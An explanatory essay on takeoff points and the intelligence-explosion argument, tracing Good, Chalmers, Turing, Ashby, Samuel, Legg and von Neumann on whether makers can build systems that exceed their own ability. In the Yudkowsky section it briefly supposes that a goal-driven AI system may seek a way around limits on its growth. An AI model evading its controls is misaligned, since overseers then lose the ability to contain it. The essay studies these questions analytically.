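# Takeoff points and whether humans can build systems that exceed human ability

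## What a takeoff point is

A takeoff point is a level of some ability at which a maker can build a system with more of that ability than the maker has. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) used the term in *The Singularity* to analyze the intelligence explosion, a conjectured process in which machines design better machines, which design better ones, and so on. He thought that people were at a takeoff point for various abilities, and he named the ability to program. Being at a takeoff point means only that people can build a system that surpasses them in some ability. It does not imply that each system will then build a better successor, though most of the interest in the idea comes from that possibility.

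### Good's argument

Chalmers took up an argument made by I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that human intelligence would fall far behind. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, and he declined to guess what principles they would use.

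Good had outlined the engineering a few years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He supposed that people had built a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the cost, he thought, they could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby, and for a small percentage more they could reach "the baby Newton and better". They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

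Chalmers gave a short deduction showing that if people design a machine that can design better machines than people can, it can also design a machine better than itself. Because people designed it, it is one of the machines people can design, and it can design something better than any of those. The deduction covers only one step. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good's argument also assumes, without stating it, that the step can repeat. Good's argument also starts from the assumption that people can build the ultraintelligent machine.

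### Chalmers's premises and where they could fail

Chalmers spelled these assumptions out. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument then has three premises:

- Equivalence: there will be AI before long, which he glossed as within centuries.
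- Extension: if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, meaning within decades.
- Amplification: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, again within decades.

Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops a system from using its ability to create intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. The argument is about what people and machines are able to build, so someone who expects governments to forbid the work can still accept every premise.

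Chalmers supported the equivalence premise mainly with brain emulation, the close simulation of a brain's internal processes. If the brain is a machine and people can one day emulate it, they will have a machine that behaves as intelligently as a person. He added that blind evolution produced human intelligence, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it faster.

The extension premise rests on the idea of an extendible method. A method for making intelligent systems is extendible if people can easily improve it so that it produces more intelligent ones. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation is not obviously extendible either, because once an emulation is accurate, making it more accurate does not make it more intelligent. Chalmers finds direct programming, machine learning and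 artificial evolution more promising, since people can usually improve a program, a learning algorithm or a selection procedure after it first works. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* that the premise does not need an unlimited method, because a small, finite extension is enough to get from AI to AI+.

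To support the amplification premise, he also had to assume a proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

Chalmers then listed three "structural obstacles" that could make the argument fail even if nobody interfered. The first is limits in intelligence space, meaning that people might already be at or near the top. The second is failure of takeoff, where higher levels of intelligence are possible but people cannot create systems that reach them. The third is diminishing returns, where people build something better than themselves but each later gain is smaller than the last. The takeoff point concerns the second obstacle, which is narrower than the other two. Someone can think that vastly greater intelligence is possible and still doubt that humans can build any of it.

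Good had already considered that machine intelligence might run into a ceiling. He thought this unlikely, and added that the ceiling might last only until specially bred human geniuses worked on the problem. Such a ceiling would depend on the builders' ability, with ordinary people below the takeoff point and their cleverer descendants at it.

A takeoff point also need not be at the human level. Chalmers noted that a system well below human intelligence could in principle start the same process if it could improve itself or design better successors. He knew of no clear case of such a system, and thought the human level was the most likely takeoff point.

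### The definition, with numbers

Many researchers doubt that intelligence is a single thing, or that anyone can compare it between people and machines. Chalmers therefore restated the argument for any ability that can be compared, using programming as his example.

Let G be a measure of the ability. It gives every system a positive number, and one system's number is higher than another's exactly when it has more of the ability. Let G′(x) be the highest G of any system that x can build. Then x is at a takeoff point for the ability when

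G′(x) > G(x).

If G measures programming, the inequality holds for a programmer who can build a better programmer.

A claim that people are at a takeoff point is testable only if it specifies how long they have and how much they may spend. Without these limits, G′ covers everything people might eventually work out how to build. Chalmers allowed centuries for people to produce the first human-level system, and he acknowledged that the line between lacking an ability and lacking the resources to use it is blurry.

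Self-amplification is a stronger condition. G is self-amplifying for x if x is at a takeoff point and, in addition, G "strictly tracks" G′ along the line of improving systems that starts from x. Strict tracking means that whenever one system a in the line has a higher score than another system b,

G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).

In its exact form, the proportionality thesis requires that a system ten per cent better than its maker be able to build things at least ten per cent better than the best its maker could build.

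Suppose people score 100 and the best system they can build scores 110. The takeoff inequality holds, and the ratio between the machine's score and its makers' is 1.1. If strict tracking also holds, the machine can build a successor that scores at least 121, which can build one that scores at least 133.1, and after n generations the score is at least 100 × 1.1ⁿ. A hundredfold gain, to 10,000, takes 49 generations, since the score is about 9,700 after 48 and 10,670 after 49. In general, with a ratio of δ per generation, the number of generations needed for a hundredfold gain is the base-δ logarithm of 100, rounded up. Strict tracking need not hold forever, only through the 49 generations in this example, and Chalmers allowed that it might hold only for systems of some particular type.

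Suppose instead that people still score 100 and still build a machine that scores 110, but the best machine it can build scores 108. People are at a takeoff point because they can build something better than themselves, but their machine is not, so the line stops after one step.

The arithmetic also does not include how long each generation takes. Forty-nine generations would take 49 years at a year each, but just over four years at a month each.

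### What depends on the scale

The scores in the example are invented, and real measures of ability are not much less arbitrary, so it matters which of these conclusions depend on how ability is scored. The takeoff inequality holds under any scoring that keeps the systems in the same order, such as one that replaces every score with its logarithm or its square. The best system that people can build is still the same system, and it still ranks above them.

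Changing the scale does not preserve proportionality. The table shows the same machines' scores on the original scale and on a base-10 logarithmic scale.

| Generation | Original score | Gain on the previous generation | Logarithm of the score | Gain on the previous generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (people) | 100 | – | 2.000 | – |
| 1 | 110 | 10% | 2.041 | 2.07% |
| 2 | 121 | 10% | 2.083 | 2.03% |
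| 10 | 259 | 10% | 2.414 | 1.74% |
| 49 | 10,672 | 10% | 4.028 | 1.04% |

On the logarithmic scale, every system builds a successor that scores 0.041 points higher than itself. That fixed addition is a shrinking percentage of a growing score, so strict tracking fails, and the hundredfold gain becomes close to a doubling. Rescoring can also make strict tracking hold where it had failed. For example, strict tracking fails for a line of systems that score 100, 110, 120 and so on. If we rescore each system as 2 raised to the power G/10, where G is its original score, every successor scores twice as much as its maker, so strict tracking holds.

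Chalmers acknowledged that for almost any measure on which his argument succeeds, there will be a rescaled one on which it fails, and he asked readers to stick to measures that fit intuitive judgments of intelligence. This helps when comparing mice with humans, but it helps less with programming ability, because few people have a firm intuition about what it means to program 1.1 times as well as someone else.

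The same problem arises in chess, where skill is measured unusually well. Ord explains that Elo ratings are essentially logarithms of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio of two players' strengths equals the odds that one beats the other. Chess programs have gained Elo points at a roughly steady rate, which is equivalent to roughly exponential growth in the underlying strength.

Claims about speed are ambiguous in the same way. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, distinguishes relative growth, where going from 1 to 2 equals going from 2 to 4, from absolute growth, where it equals going from 2 to 3. Exponential growth, which is how he reads Chalmers's model, counts as accelerating only if one measures absolute growth. Ord found that growth past every limit within a finite time is a more robust feature than the rest, because if a score grows this way, so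 does its logarithm. But a measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of answers that a system gets right, cannot grow this way.

A claim that people are at a takeoff point for some ability requires only an agreed ranking of systems by that ability. Predicting that the ability will then explode, or how fast, also requires choosing a scale to measure it.

### Chess and programming

Takeoff requires that a system surpass its makers, and that the ability in which it surpasses them be one that can build further systems. Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM, met only the first condition. It beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and played far better chess than any of the engineers who made it. Taken literally, the inequality implies that people have been at a takeoff point for chess for decades. But no takeoff followed, because Deep Blue could not design any chess computer,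 and a stronger Deep Blue would have been no closer to doing so. People built the better chess programs that came later.

Even among the human contributions, chess skill mattered little. A strong programmer who is mediocre at chess can write a program that beats grandmasters, while a grandmaster who cannot program can't write one. G measures chess skill, but programming skill determines G′, and improving one skill doesn't change the other.

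Programming is a more interesting case than chess because skill at programming overlaps with skill at building AI systems. AI systems are software, so a better programmer might also be better at building systems that program, and Chalmers called it "not unreasonable" to expect this. But the overlap is only partial. Much of the work of making an AI system may be choosing what to try, gathering data or waiting for experiments to run. A system could be superb at writing code to order and still add little to the design of its successor, in which case programming would be more like chess.

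### One expert, a team or a research community

G′(x) > G(x) compares what x can build with what x can do, so x has to be the same on both sides. Good compared his machine with any one man. Chalmers defined AI+ by comparison with the most intelligent human, but he wrote "Let AI0 be us" when describing the builder. If "us" means a laboratory or a whole profession, building a system that exceeds any one person does not show that the system exceeds the group that built it.

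The first question is whether a single expert programmer, working alone, could write a program that programs better than they do. Almost nobody builds anything important alone in that sense, because the compiler, the chips and the published methods all come from other people. A programmer who uses them is no longer the only builder.

Suppose fifty programmers each score 100, but perform as a group at 300 by dividing the work, checking one another and pooling what they know. Together they build a system that scores 150. The team is not at a takeoff point, because G for the team is 300 and G′ is only 150. This is true even though the system outscores every member of the team and newspapers will reasonably report that it programs better than its makers. The system also can't take over the team's job, because building it took 300 points' worth of programming and it has only half of that.

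The third possible baseline is a whole research community. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) describes a position, which he attributes roughly to the economist Robin Hanson, that no single agent contributes more than a tiny fraction of the progress in computer science, and that this would still be true after AI systems equal to people arrive. If this is right, a system that outdoes the best individual researcher is one more very good researcher among many thousands, and a successor would have to exceed the community's ability to make progress. Yudkowsky himself writes of "agencies" rather than agents when he discusses builders smarter than people, to include well-coordinated groups.

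People can run many copies of one program, and run them fast, which complicates the comparison in the machine's favour. A thousand copies of the 150-point system might outperform the fifty programmers if they can divide the work and catch one another's errors as well as people do. The proper comparison is then between two groups, and the copies together could program better than the team even though no single copy could. Chalmers stipulated that a system which merely runs faster is not more intelligent, but speed does matter to somebody deciding whether a machine can replace a team on work with a deadline.

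Which of the three baselines to use depends on the question. An employer may care how a system compares with the single expert. Judging whether machines could carry on AI development by themselves requires comparing them with at least the team, and probably the community.

### Chalmers's case for programming

Chalmers wrote remarkably little about the first step, given how much depends on it. His answer to the possible failure of takeoff is three sentences long. In the first, he refers back to his arguments for AI and AI+, which he took as a sign that people have reached a takeoff point for several abilities, including programming. In the other two, he asserts a prima facie case that people can emulate physical systems such as brains, and another that they can then improve on those emulations.

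An accurate emulation of a good programmer's brain would be a good programmer, so emulation alone would only make G′ equal to G. Going higher would require improving the emulation, and Chalmers himself says emulation is not obviously an extendible method. He suggested that engineers could get round this by modifying emulated brains, learning from them how thinking works, or running them quickly and in large clusters to speed up the search for another method. But running them quickly does not by itself raise their intelligence as he defined it, and using a cluster raises the question of baselines again. The argument then depends on researchers finding improvements by studying a working mind, or on machine learning exceeding G in some other way. Both are plausible, but neither is specific to programming, and he gave no separate evidence about programmers or programs.

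He considered the objection that humans can create human-level intelligence but nothing beyond it, and found little initial plausibility in it. It would certainly be an odd coincidence if the limit fell exactly there. But this reply works only against someone who already grants that people can make a human-level machine. A more thorough sceptic can put the limit anywhere below the human level, which requires no coincidence, and the argument then depends entirely on emulation and the equivalence premise.

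Chalmers said that he had no knockdown arguments, and his phrase "prima facie" implies a presumption rather than a proof. He also expected the main dispute to be about other parts of the argument. Diminishing returns seemed to him perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. In his reply to 26 commentaries, he called the proportionality thesis the key issue and regretted that none of them had concentrated on it. Thorstad later challenged the growth assumptions, granting for the sake of argument that machines may come meaningfully close to human intelligence.

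Chalmers had no working example to point to in 2010. He wrote then that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms for AI, and that he would be surprised to see a human-level system within three decades.

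## Whether a maker's own ability limits what it can make

Deep Blue played better chess than the engineers who built it, which refutes the general claim that nobody can build a thing with more ability than the builder has. Many people have found that claim obvious, and if it were true, no maker could be at a takeoff point for anything. Examining the arguments for it still helps to establish what a maker does have to supply.

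### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

Ada Lovelace published the best-known version of this argument in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything, and that it could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". On this view, someone who does not know how to play chess well cannot order a machine to play it well.

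Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, answered Lovelace's objection by saying that machines often surprised him. He attributed the view that machines cannot surprise people to the false assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. A programmer knows the instructions but usually has to run the program to find out what they lead to. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, restated Lovelace's point by calling a computer's conclusions the logical consequences of its data and program. That is correct, but the theorems of geometry are also logical consequences of a few axioms, and people took centuries to find them.

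In *Chess* (1953), Turing disputed the claim that nobody can program a machine to play better than they play themselves, although his own experience gave it some support. He had written a set of rules for choosing chess moves by examining his own thinking, and he called the result "a caricature of my own play". A weak player checkmated it on move 29, after it made oversights much like Turing's own. Turing compared the claim with the statement that no animal can swallow an animal heavier than itself, and thought both were false. He suggested that people accept them too easily because ordinary experience supports them and because everyone assumes there must be some slick proof.

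His counterexample was speed. He estimated that a man might need 45 seconds to count the 30 possible moves in a position, and a machine one second. If every position offers 30 moves, looking one move further takes 30 times as much work, so a machine 45 times as fast can look little more than one move further in the same time. But one extra move can be enough to beat an otherwise identical player.

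### Wiener and Samuel

Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM, soon had a more interesting counterexample, a program that improved by learning. In 1959 he reported that a computer could learn to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program, after 8 or 10 hours of machine playing time. He gave it the rules, a sense of direction and a redundant, incomplete list of features of a position that might matter. He did not specify how much each feature should count, or even whether it was good or bad. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* notes that the program never played as well as its publicity suggested, but it could be better than Samuel without being a champion.

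Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, saw the checkers result as evidence that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine which has not been put into it. Wiener explained that a learning program stops from time to time to work out which weighting of its factors best fits the games won as opposed to those lost, then plays on with the new weights. He wrote that the program overtook its programmer in 10 to 20 hours. The set of factors stayed fixed, but people who had played such programs found their tactics, and even their weighting, original. Wiener also took this as a warning that people may not understand what a fast machine is doing until long after it has finished.

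Samuel replied in the journal *Science* that September, defending the belief that Wiener had attacked. In the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

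Samuel's claim is consistent with his own demonstration that a program could learn to outplay its author. He was writing about where a machine's goals come from, while Wiener was writing about how well a machine can pursue them and whether people can keep up. Samuel gave his program the goal of winning and a procedure for adjusting its weights, but not the weights themselves, because he did not know them. Wiener was right that the program exceeded its author, and Samuel could agree without changing his view about will.

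### Ashby's chess-player

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and another pioneer of cybernetics, had worked through the question in 1952, first at one of the interdisciplinary Macy conferences on cybernetics and then in a longer paper, *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?* He chose the word "outplay" to exclude Turing's answer. A machine that wins by calculating further than its designer is not puzzling, so Ashby supposed that a designer who sees three moves ahead builds a machine that also sees only three. To win, the machine would need better judgment of positions than the designer could give it.

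He compared the designer to a father who plays badly and wants his son to become a champion. The father can safely teach the rules. His advice on good play is only as good as his judgment, and the son may do better to ignore it and learn from winning and losing.

The designer's situation is worse in one respect, because a program cannot depart from its instructions. If a mediocre player writes the rules for which moves a machine considers, those rules will exclude the best move in some positions, and the machine will never play it there, however long it runs. The index to Ashby's journal at ashby.info summarizes one entry in nearly these terms, stating that eliminating wrong moves at chess "may eliminate too much". Ashby's remedy was to vary the machine's way of playing at random and keep the variations that won games.

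Two engineers at the conference, Julian Bigelow and Jerome Wiesner, objected that randomness adds no information. They were right about the random source, since coin tosses have nothing to do with chess and cannot indicate which of two moves is better. If 1,024 strategies are equally likely to be the best, identifying the best one takes ten bits of information, because each yes-or-no answer can at most halve the field and 2¹⁰ = 1,024. All ten bits come from the results of games, which supply at most one bit per win or loss, and less in practice because a poor strategy sometimes wins.

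But Ashby was right about the machine. It can only select by results among the strategies it tries, and random variation makes it try some that its designer would have ruled out. True randomness isn't essential, since trying every strategy in a fixed order would also work. Ashby's own demonstration machine, the homeostat, took its roughly 300,000 combinations of settings from a fixed table of random numbers.

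According to the introduction to Ashby's papers in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of his collected writings that sums up the longer paper, a machine can eventually show more design than its designer put in if the designer arranges for it to use information from its own experience. Ashby therefore counted the environment as part of the machine's true designer. This settles most of the dispute, because the extra information does have a source, as Bigelow and Wiesner would have insisted, but that source need not be the person who built the machine.

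### Intelligence as selection

Ashby made the idea general in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956). He argued that producing ideas is easy and choosing among them is hard. A child might doodle the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1, and Ashby calculated that the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air spell it out in code over a hundred thousand times a second. But the child would just as readily write that the sum is 2. Learning mathematics makes the child more selective. On this account, solving a problem means selecting an answer from all the possible answers.

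A designer can make a small selection that sets up a much larger one. A critic could object that a device selects only what its designer made it select. Ashby compared this critic to a medieval engineer who knows levers and pulleys and concludes that no machine can put out more work than a man puts in. A man who shovels coal into a furnace can keep a whole factory running without violating the conservation of energy, because his small effort releases the much larger energy of the coal. Ashby's example of such a selection was a man who knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, and decides to call Green, which is a choice between two, or one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, a selection of log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits.

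The amount of selection is a poor measure of intelligence. In the plumber example, the secretary selects 15.6 bits' worth without any judgment about plumbers, which doesn't make the secretary the cleverer of the two. The amplification is more impressive when people can say what they want but don't know how to get it. For example, Ashby imagined asking a machine for a form of social organization that would stay stable with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family.

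The designer's ability still matters in this scheme, because the designer has to supply a checker, meaning anything that tells good outputs from bad. Ashby's machine stops searching only when a result passes its built-in test, so a bad test produces a bad answer. A society could meet all three of his conditions and still be intolerable in other ways. Wiener similarly worried that machines trained on war games might win on points while sacrificing everything their owners cared about. A checker is easy to supply for chess, because the rules determine who has won and a beginner can apply them.

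The designer also has to supply enough time for the search. Ashby took seriously the objection that the search might last forever, though he overstated the problem for chess. He considered ten pieces on each side, with about six moves each, and calculated that a machine examining a million possibilities a second would need nearly a billion billion years to look two moves ahead for both players. He calculated as if all ten pieces moved on every turn. Since only one does, there are about 60 possible moves a turn and 60⁴, or about 13 million, sequences, which his machine could examine in about 13 seconds.

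His general point about time holds despite the mistake. Suppose a solution has a thousand components with a hundred possibilities each. Testing every combination at one a second would take a number of years nearly two thousand digits long. If the machine can test each component separately, it needs only 100,000 tests, which take a little over a day. Ashby thought that most real problems lie somewhere between these extremes, and that searchers can also save time by working on a model. He noted that Leverrier and Adams found Neptune in a few months with pencil and paper, when a search by telescope might have taken a lifetime. So whether a designer can exceed their own ability in this way depends partly on how far the problem can be divided into parts that can be tested separately.

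### The description-length bound

A more mathematical form of the objection uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the digits will produce them. *Complexity and Intelligence*, a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky, discusses a challenge to self-improving minds based on this quantity.

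The underlying bound is easy to prove. If a program p runs on input d and prints y, then p and d together are a description of y, so

K(y) ≤ |p| + |d| + c,

where K(y) is the complexity of y, the bars stand for length in bits, and c is a small overhead for combining the two. Suppose a system with a million-bit description, cut off from the world, writes a successor. The successor's complexity is at most about a million bits. The same is true of the thousandth successor, because "run the original and take the thousandth successor" is a complete description of it, only slightly longer than the original's. If intelligence were complexity, a sealed system could never build anything appreciably more intelligent than itself.

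But complexity is different from skill. Suppose the rules of chess end every game after finitely many moves. A program that contains those rules, follows every possible line of play to the end and picks a move that leads to the best result it can force would then play perfectly, and it might fit on a few pages. It may even have a shorter description than Turing's far weaker player, since it needs none of his bonuses for castling, defended pieces and advanced pawns. However, it would need an impractical amount of computing. Practical programs such as AlphaZero get much of the benefit with far less computing. Plus' *Robots play games* explains that AlphaZero received the rules of chess and learned its strategies by playing against itself.

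Self-play also clears up a puzzle left over from Ashby's dispute with the engineers, which is where a machine that plays only against itself gets the information it needs. The results of its games follow from the rules, as theorems follow from axioms, and the machine uses its computing time to work them out. A beginner can know exactly the same rules as a perfect player without having worked out what follows from them.

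The bound also stops applying once the system has contact with the world, because everything it reads or measures counts towards |d|. One comment in the discussion of *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* makes this point, noting that in the argument the original writes its successor before observing anything. Another raises the question of whether the argument would also rule out evolution, or a child who learns while their brain grows. Both happen, so an argument that ruled them out would be wrong.

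Making a program more complex is not enough to make it more skilled, either. Storing the results of a million coin tosses in a chess program will almost certainly raise its complexity by about a million bits, but it will not improve the program's play, because those bits only describe the tosses. In this technical sense randomness does add information, contrary to what Bigelow and Wiesner said.

### Legg's theorem

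The strongest formal result on the other side connects complexity to prediction, an ability that does resemble intelligence. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg considered programs that read a sequence of zeros and ones and guess the next symbol. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg proved that any predictor, even one with unlimited time, memory and data, must have a complexity of at least about n to be able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n.

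For any given predictor, the proof constructs an endless sequence in which the predictor guesses every symbol wrong. Each symbol is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the previous ones. The sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, because a program can generate it with a copy of the predictor and one extra instruction to flip each guess. A predictor of 1,000 bits therefore fails on some sequence with a complexity of about 1,000 bits, and a predictor needs about a million bits to learn every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits.

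Combined with the description-length bound, this limits what a maker can make. Let G(x) be the largest n for which system x can learn every sequence of complexity up to n. G(x) cannot be much above x's complexity, and the same limit applies to the G of anything x builds without outside information. A maker without outside information could still be at a takeoff point, because its G might be well below its complexity, leaving room for a better successor. But the whole line of successors would eventually reach a ceiling that none of them could raise, however clever they were.

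Random bits would hardly help. Legg showed that a predictor of slightly more than n bits is enough. The extra knowledge in his construction is the number of programs up to n bits long that keep producing output forever, and a machine would have about one chance in 2ⁿ⁺¹ of guessing that number at random.

The theorem matters less for real predictors, because the sequences that require complex predictors are extremely hard to compute. Legg proved that one simple predictor learns every sequence that some program can generate in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for the nth symbol, apart from a finite stretch at the start. For the hundredth symbol, 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰ steps, which would take about 40,000 years on a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second. Any program that generates a sequence requiring a complex predictor must reach or exceed this limit again and again. As far as anyone knows, weather, language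 and chess games don't require that much computation.

This simple predictor is impractical because it runs every program up to a certain length for an enormous number of steps. Legg acknowledged that prediction becomes trivial if the time for generating a sequence is limited but the predictor's time is not, and that a realistic theory would have to limit both. He also noted that his proof works for computing time as well as for complexity, so a predictor that can learn everything of a given computational difficulty must itself do about that much computing. People can meet this requirement by using bigger computers, without becoming cleverer themselves.

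Legg also concluded that in any consistent formal system of mathematics, once n passes a certain level, nobody can prove that a particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to n, even when it does. He estimated this level at around 1,000 bits, which is shorter than most paragraphs. Developing very general predictors must therefore, he argued, become mainly experimental at some point. A maker can still build such a predictor and find that it works well on every test, without a proof of how much it can learn.

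### Computability and self-knowledge

Selmer Bringsjord, one of the philosophers who commented on Chalmers's article, argued for a different kind of limit. Computer scientists classify machines by the problems they can solve given unlimited time. Ordinary computers are at the level of Turing machines, a mathematical model of computation. A super-Turing machine, if one could exist, would solve problems that no Turing machine can, such as deciding for every program whether it will ever stop. As Chalmers restates the main argument, a Turing-level system can never create a super-Turing one, so a process that starts from ordinary AI can never reach AI++. Bringsjord added that people are super-Turing and that AI therefore cannot match them.

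Chalmers replied that a computational class is far too coarse to measure intelligence. If people are at the Turing level, then so are mice, apes and Einstein, and Bringsjord gave no reason to think that any human is near the top of that level. This seems to refute the main argument. Turing's chess rules, which lost to a weak opponent, are at the Turing level, and so is the perfect player described above, which nobody could beat.

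He also questioned the claim that a Turing-level system cannot create a super-Turing one. The mathematics rules this out only if the system is limited to its internal resources and digital inputs. If nature contains processes that no computer can simulate, a machine that can handle physical materials might build something that uses those processes, just as Ashby's machine could draw on more than its designer's knowledge.

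Chalmers said that arguments from Gödel's theorem, which concerns the limits of formal proof, fail to show that people are super-Turing. Even if people were super-Turing, the cause would presumably be natural processes in their brains, and engineers might learn to use those processes in machines.

Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher, objected that designing a system with greater than human intelligence would require a complete understanding of the human mind, which people do not have. Chalmers answered that a brute-force brain emulation needs little theory, and that artificial evolution and machine learning may reach intelligence by a route unlike the human one. Samuel's checkers program was an earlier, small-scale example of the second point. Samuel did not have to understand how he or a better player judged a position, because the program learned the weights itself.

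## Chain reactions, self-reproduction and evolution as analogies for a threshold

A maker can exceed its own ability if it has a good checker and enough time to search, but a chimpanzee with a chessboard will not build a chess program. People who write about takeoff points therefore usually assume a threshold of ability above which makers can build something better than themselves and below which they cannot. The definition of a takeoff point does not guarantee such a threshold. In an earlier example, people could build a machine better than themselves, but that machine could not build one better than itself, so the less able maker was at a takeoff point and the more able one was not. Most of the support for a threshold comes from analogies with better-understood processes.

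### Turing's atomic pile

Turing suggested one such analogy in 1950, when he returned to Lovelace's objection. He wrote that a person can "inject" an idea into a machine, which responds and then falls quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. He compared this with an atomic pile (an early name for a nuclear reactor) too small to sustain a chain reaction. A neutron that enters such a pile causes a disturbance that eventually dies away. In a large enough pile, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile.

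Turing thought that most human minds are "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to one produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. He thought a fairly small proportion are supercritical and may turn one idea into a whole theory. Animal minds seemed clearly subcritical to him, and he asked whether anyone could make a supercritical machine.

Physicists describe a pile by its multiplication factor, k, the average number of neutrons that each neutron gives rise to in the next generation. If k is 0.9, 100 neutrons lead to 90, then 81, and fewer than one after 44 generations. If k is 1.1, the number grows by ten per cent each generation. At a k of 0.9 the pile is subcritical, but the original 100 neutrons still produce 900 more before the reaction dies out. Similarly, a subcritical mind could be quite productive if other people kept supplying it with ideas.

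In a nuclear pile, a gradual change can have an abrupt effect. Engineers can add layer after layer of uranium with little result, until one more layer of the same material starts a self-sustaining reaction. If minds work the same way, many small improvements to a machine might achieve little until one more makes a great difference.

But Turing's k measures how many ideas are produced, while a takeoff point concerns how good the products are. A neutron in the fiftieth generation is no better at splitting uranium than one in the first. Someone who turns one idea into a theory with hundreds of parts would count as supercritical even if every part were wrong. Turing himself called the comparison one of his "recitations tending to produce belief" rather than a convincing argument.

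The analogy also doesn't specify whether k applies to a single person or to a group. Adding uranium raises k because a neutron has more chances to hit an atom before it leaves the pile. Ideas are similarly lost when nobody else hears them, so a group of people who talk to one another could be supercritical even if every member is subcritical.

### Yudkowsky's multiplication factor

Yudkowsky used the pile in 2013 to introduce a different k, the return a system gets when it uses its improvements to make further improvements. He called the outcome an "intelligence fizzle" if k is below one, "combustion" if it is slightly above one, and an "explosion" if it is well above.

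This k can be below one even when every maker is at a takeoff point. Suppose people score 100 and build a machine that scores 110, and each later gain is 0.9 times the previous one. The next machines score 119 and 127.1. Each machine builds a better one, but the scores approach 200 without reaching it. If each gain is 1.1 times the previous one, the scores grow without limit. Yudkowsky's threshold therefore separates self-sustaining improvement from improvement that levels off, and a maker can be at a takeoff point on either side of it.

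He described the first human-made critical reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. The pile had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down after 28 minutes. The level rose this slowly because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came from the later breakdown of fission products rather than directly from fission. Without these delayed neutrons, k would have been 0.9946. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, or 1,200 times as fast, solely because each generation would have been shorter.

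Fermi calculated beforehand that the pile would become critical between its 56th and 57th layers. Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody understands possible mind designs well enough to do a similar calculation, and said he was not arguing by analogy. He also noted that uranium bricks do not try to push out a control rod, whereas an AI system with a goal may look for a way around whatever limits its growth.

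### Von Neumann's complexity threshold

The mathematician John von Neumann came closer to the question by asking what machines can build. His 1949 lectures, published in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966), describe two opposite conclusions that both seem obvious. A machine should always be more complicated than anything it builds, because it must contain a complete description of the product as well as rules for putting it together. Yet organisms produce others like themselves, and very simple organisms have had far more complicated descendants.

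He concluded that automata below a critical size can make only simpler automata, while those above it can make ones as complicated as themselves or more so, in a process that can become "explosive". He guessed that the critical size was in the millions of parts, if the parts were simple and came in one or two dozen kinds.

To show that a machine can reproduce itself, he imagined one floating among a supply of loose parts. It has three components:

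- A constructor, A, reads a coded description of any machine and assembles that machine.
- A copier, B, duplicates any description.
- A controller, C, runs the constructor and then the copier, and attaches the copied description to the new machine.

If the whole machine starts with a description of A, B and C, it builds another machine like itself, with its own copy of the description. The machine first follows the description as instructions and then copies it without interpreting it, so the description does not have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on forever.

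If somebody adds a further device, D, to the description, the machine builds a machine more complicated than itself. The new machine has A, B, C and D, although its builder has no D, and it comes with a description from which it can build more of the same kind.

The lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* explain that von Neumann considered self-reproduction alone trivial, since crystals copy themselves without becoming more complex, and that he wanted to know what machines need in order to evolve. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of the subject, adds that he saw reproduction and evolution as a way to get complex automata that could solve real problems.

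Von Neumann admitted that his threshold would remain a vague idea until somebody properly defined "complication", by which he meant roughly the ability to do difficult and involved things. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* later made part of the idea exact. It assigns each entity a "generation rank" and proves that in most cases the rank falls irreversibly from parent to descendant, but that an entity above a threshold rank can avoid this decline.

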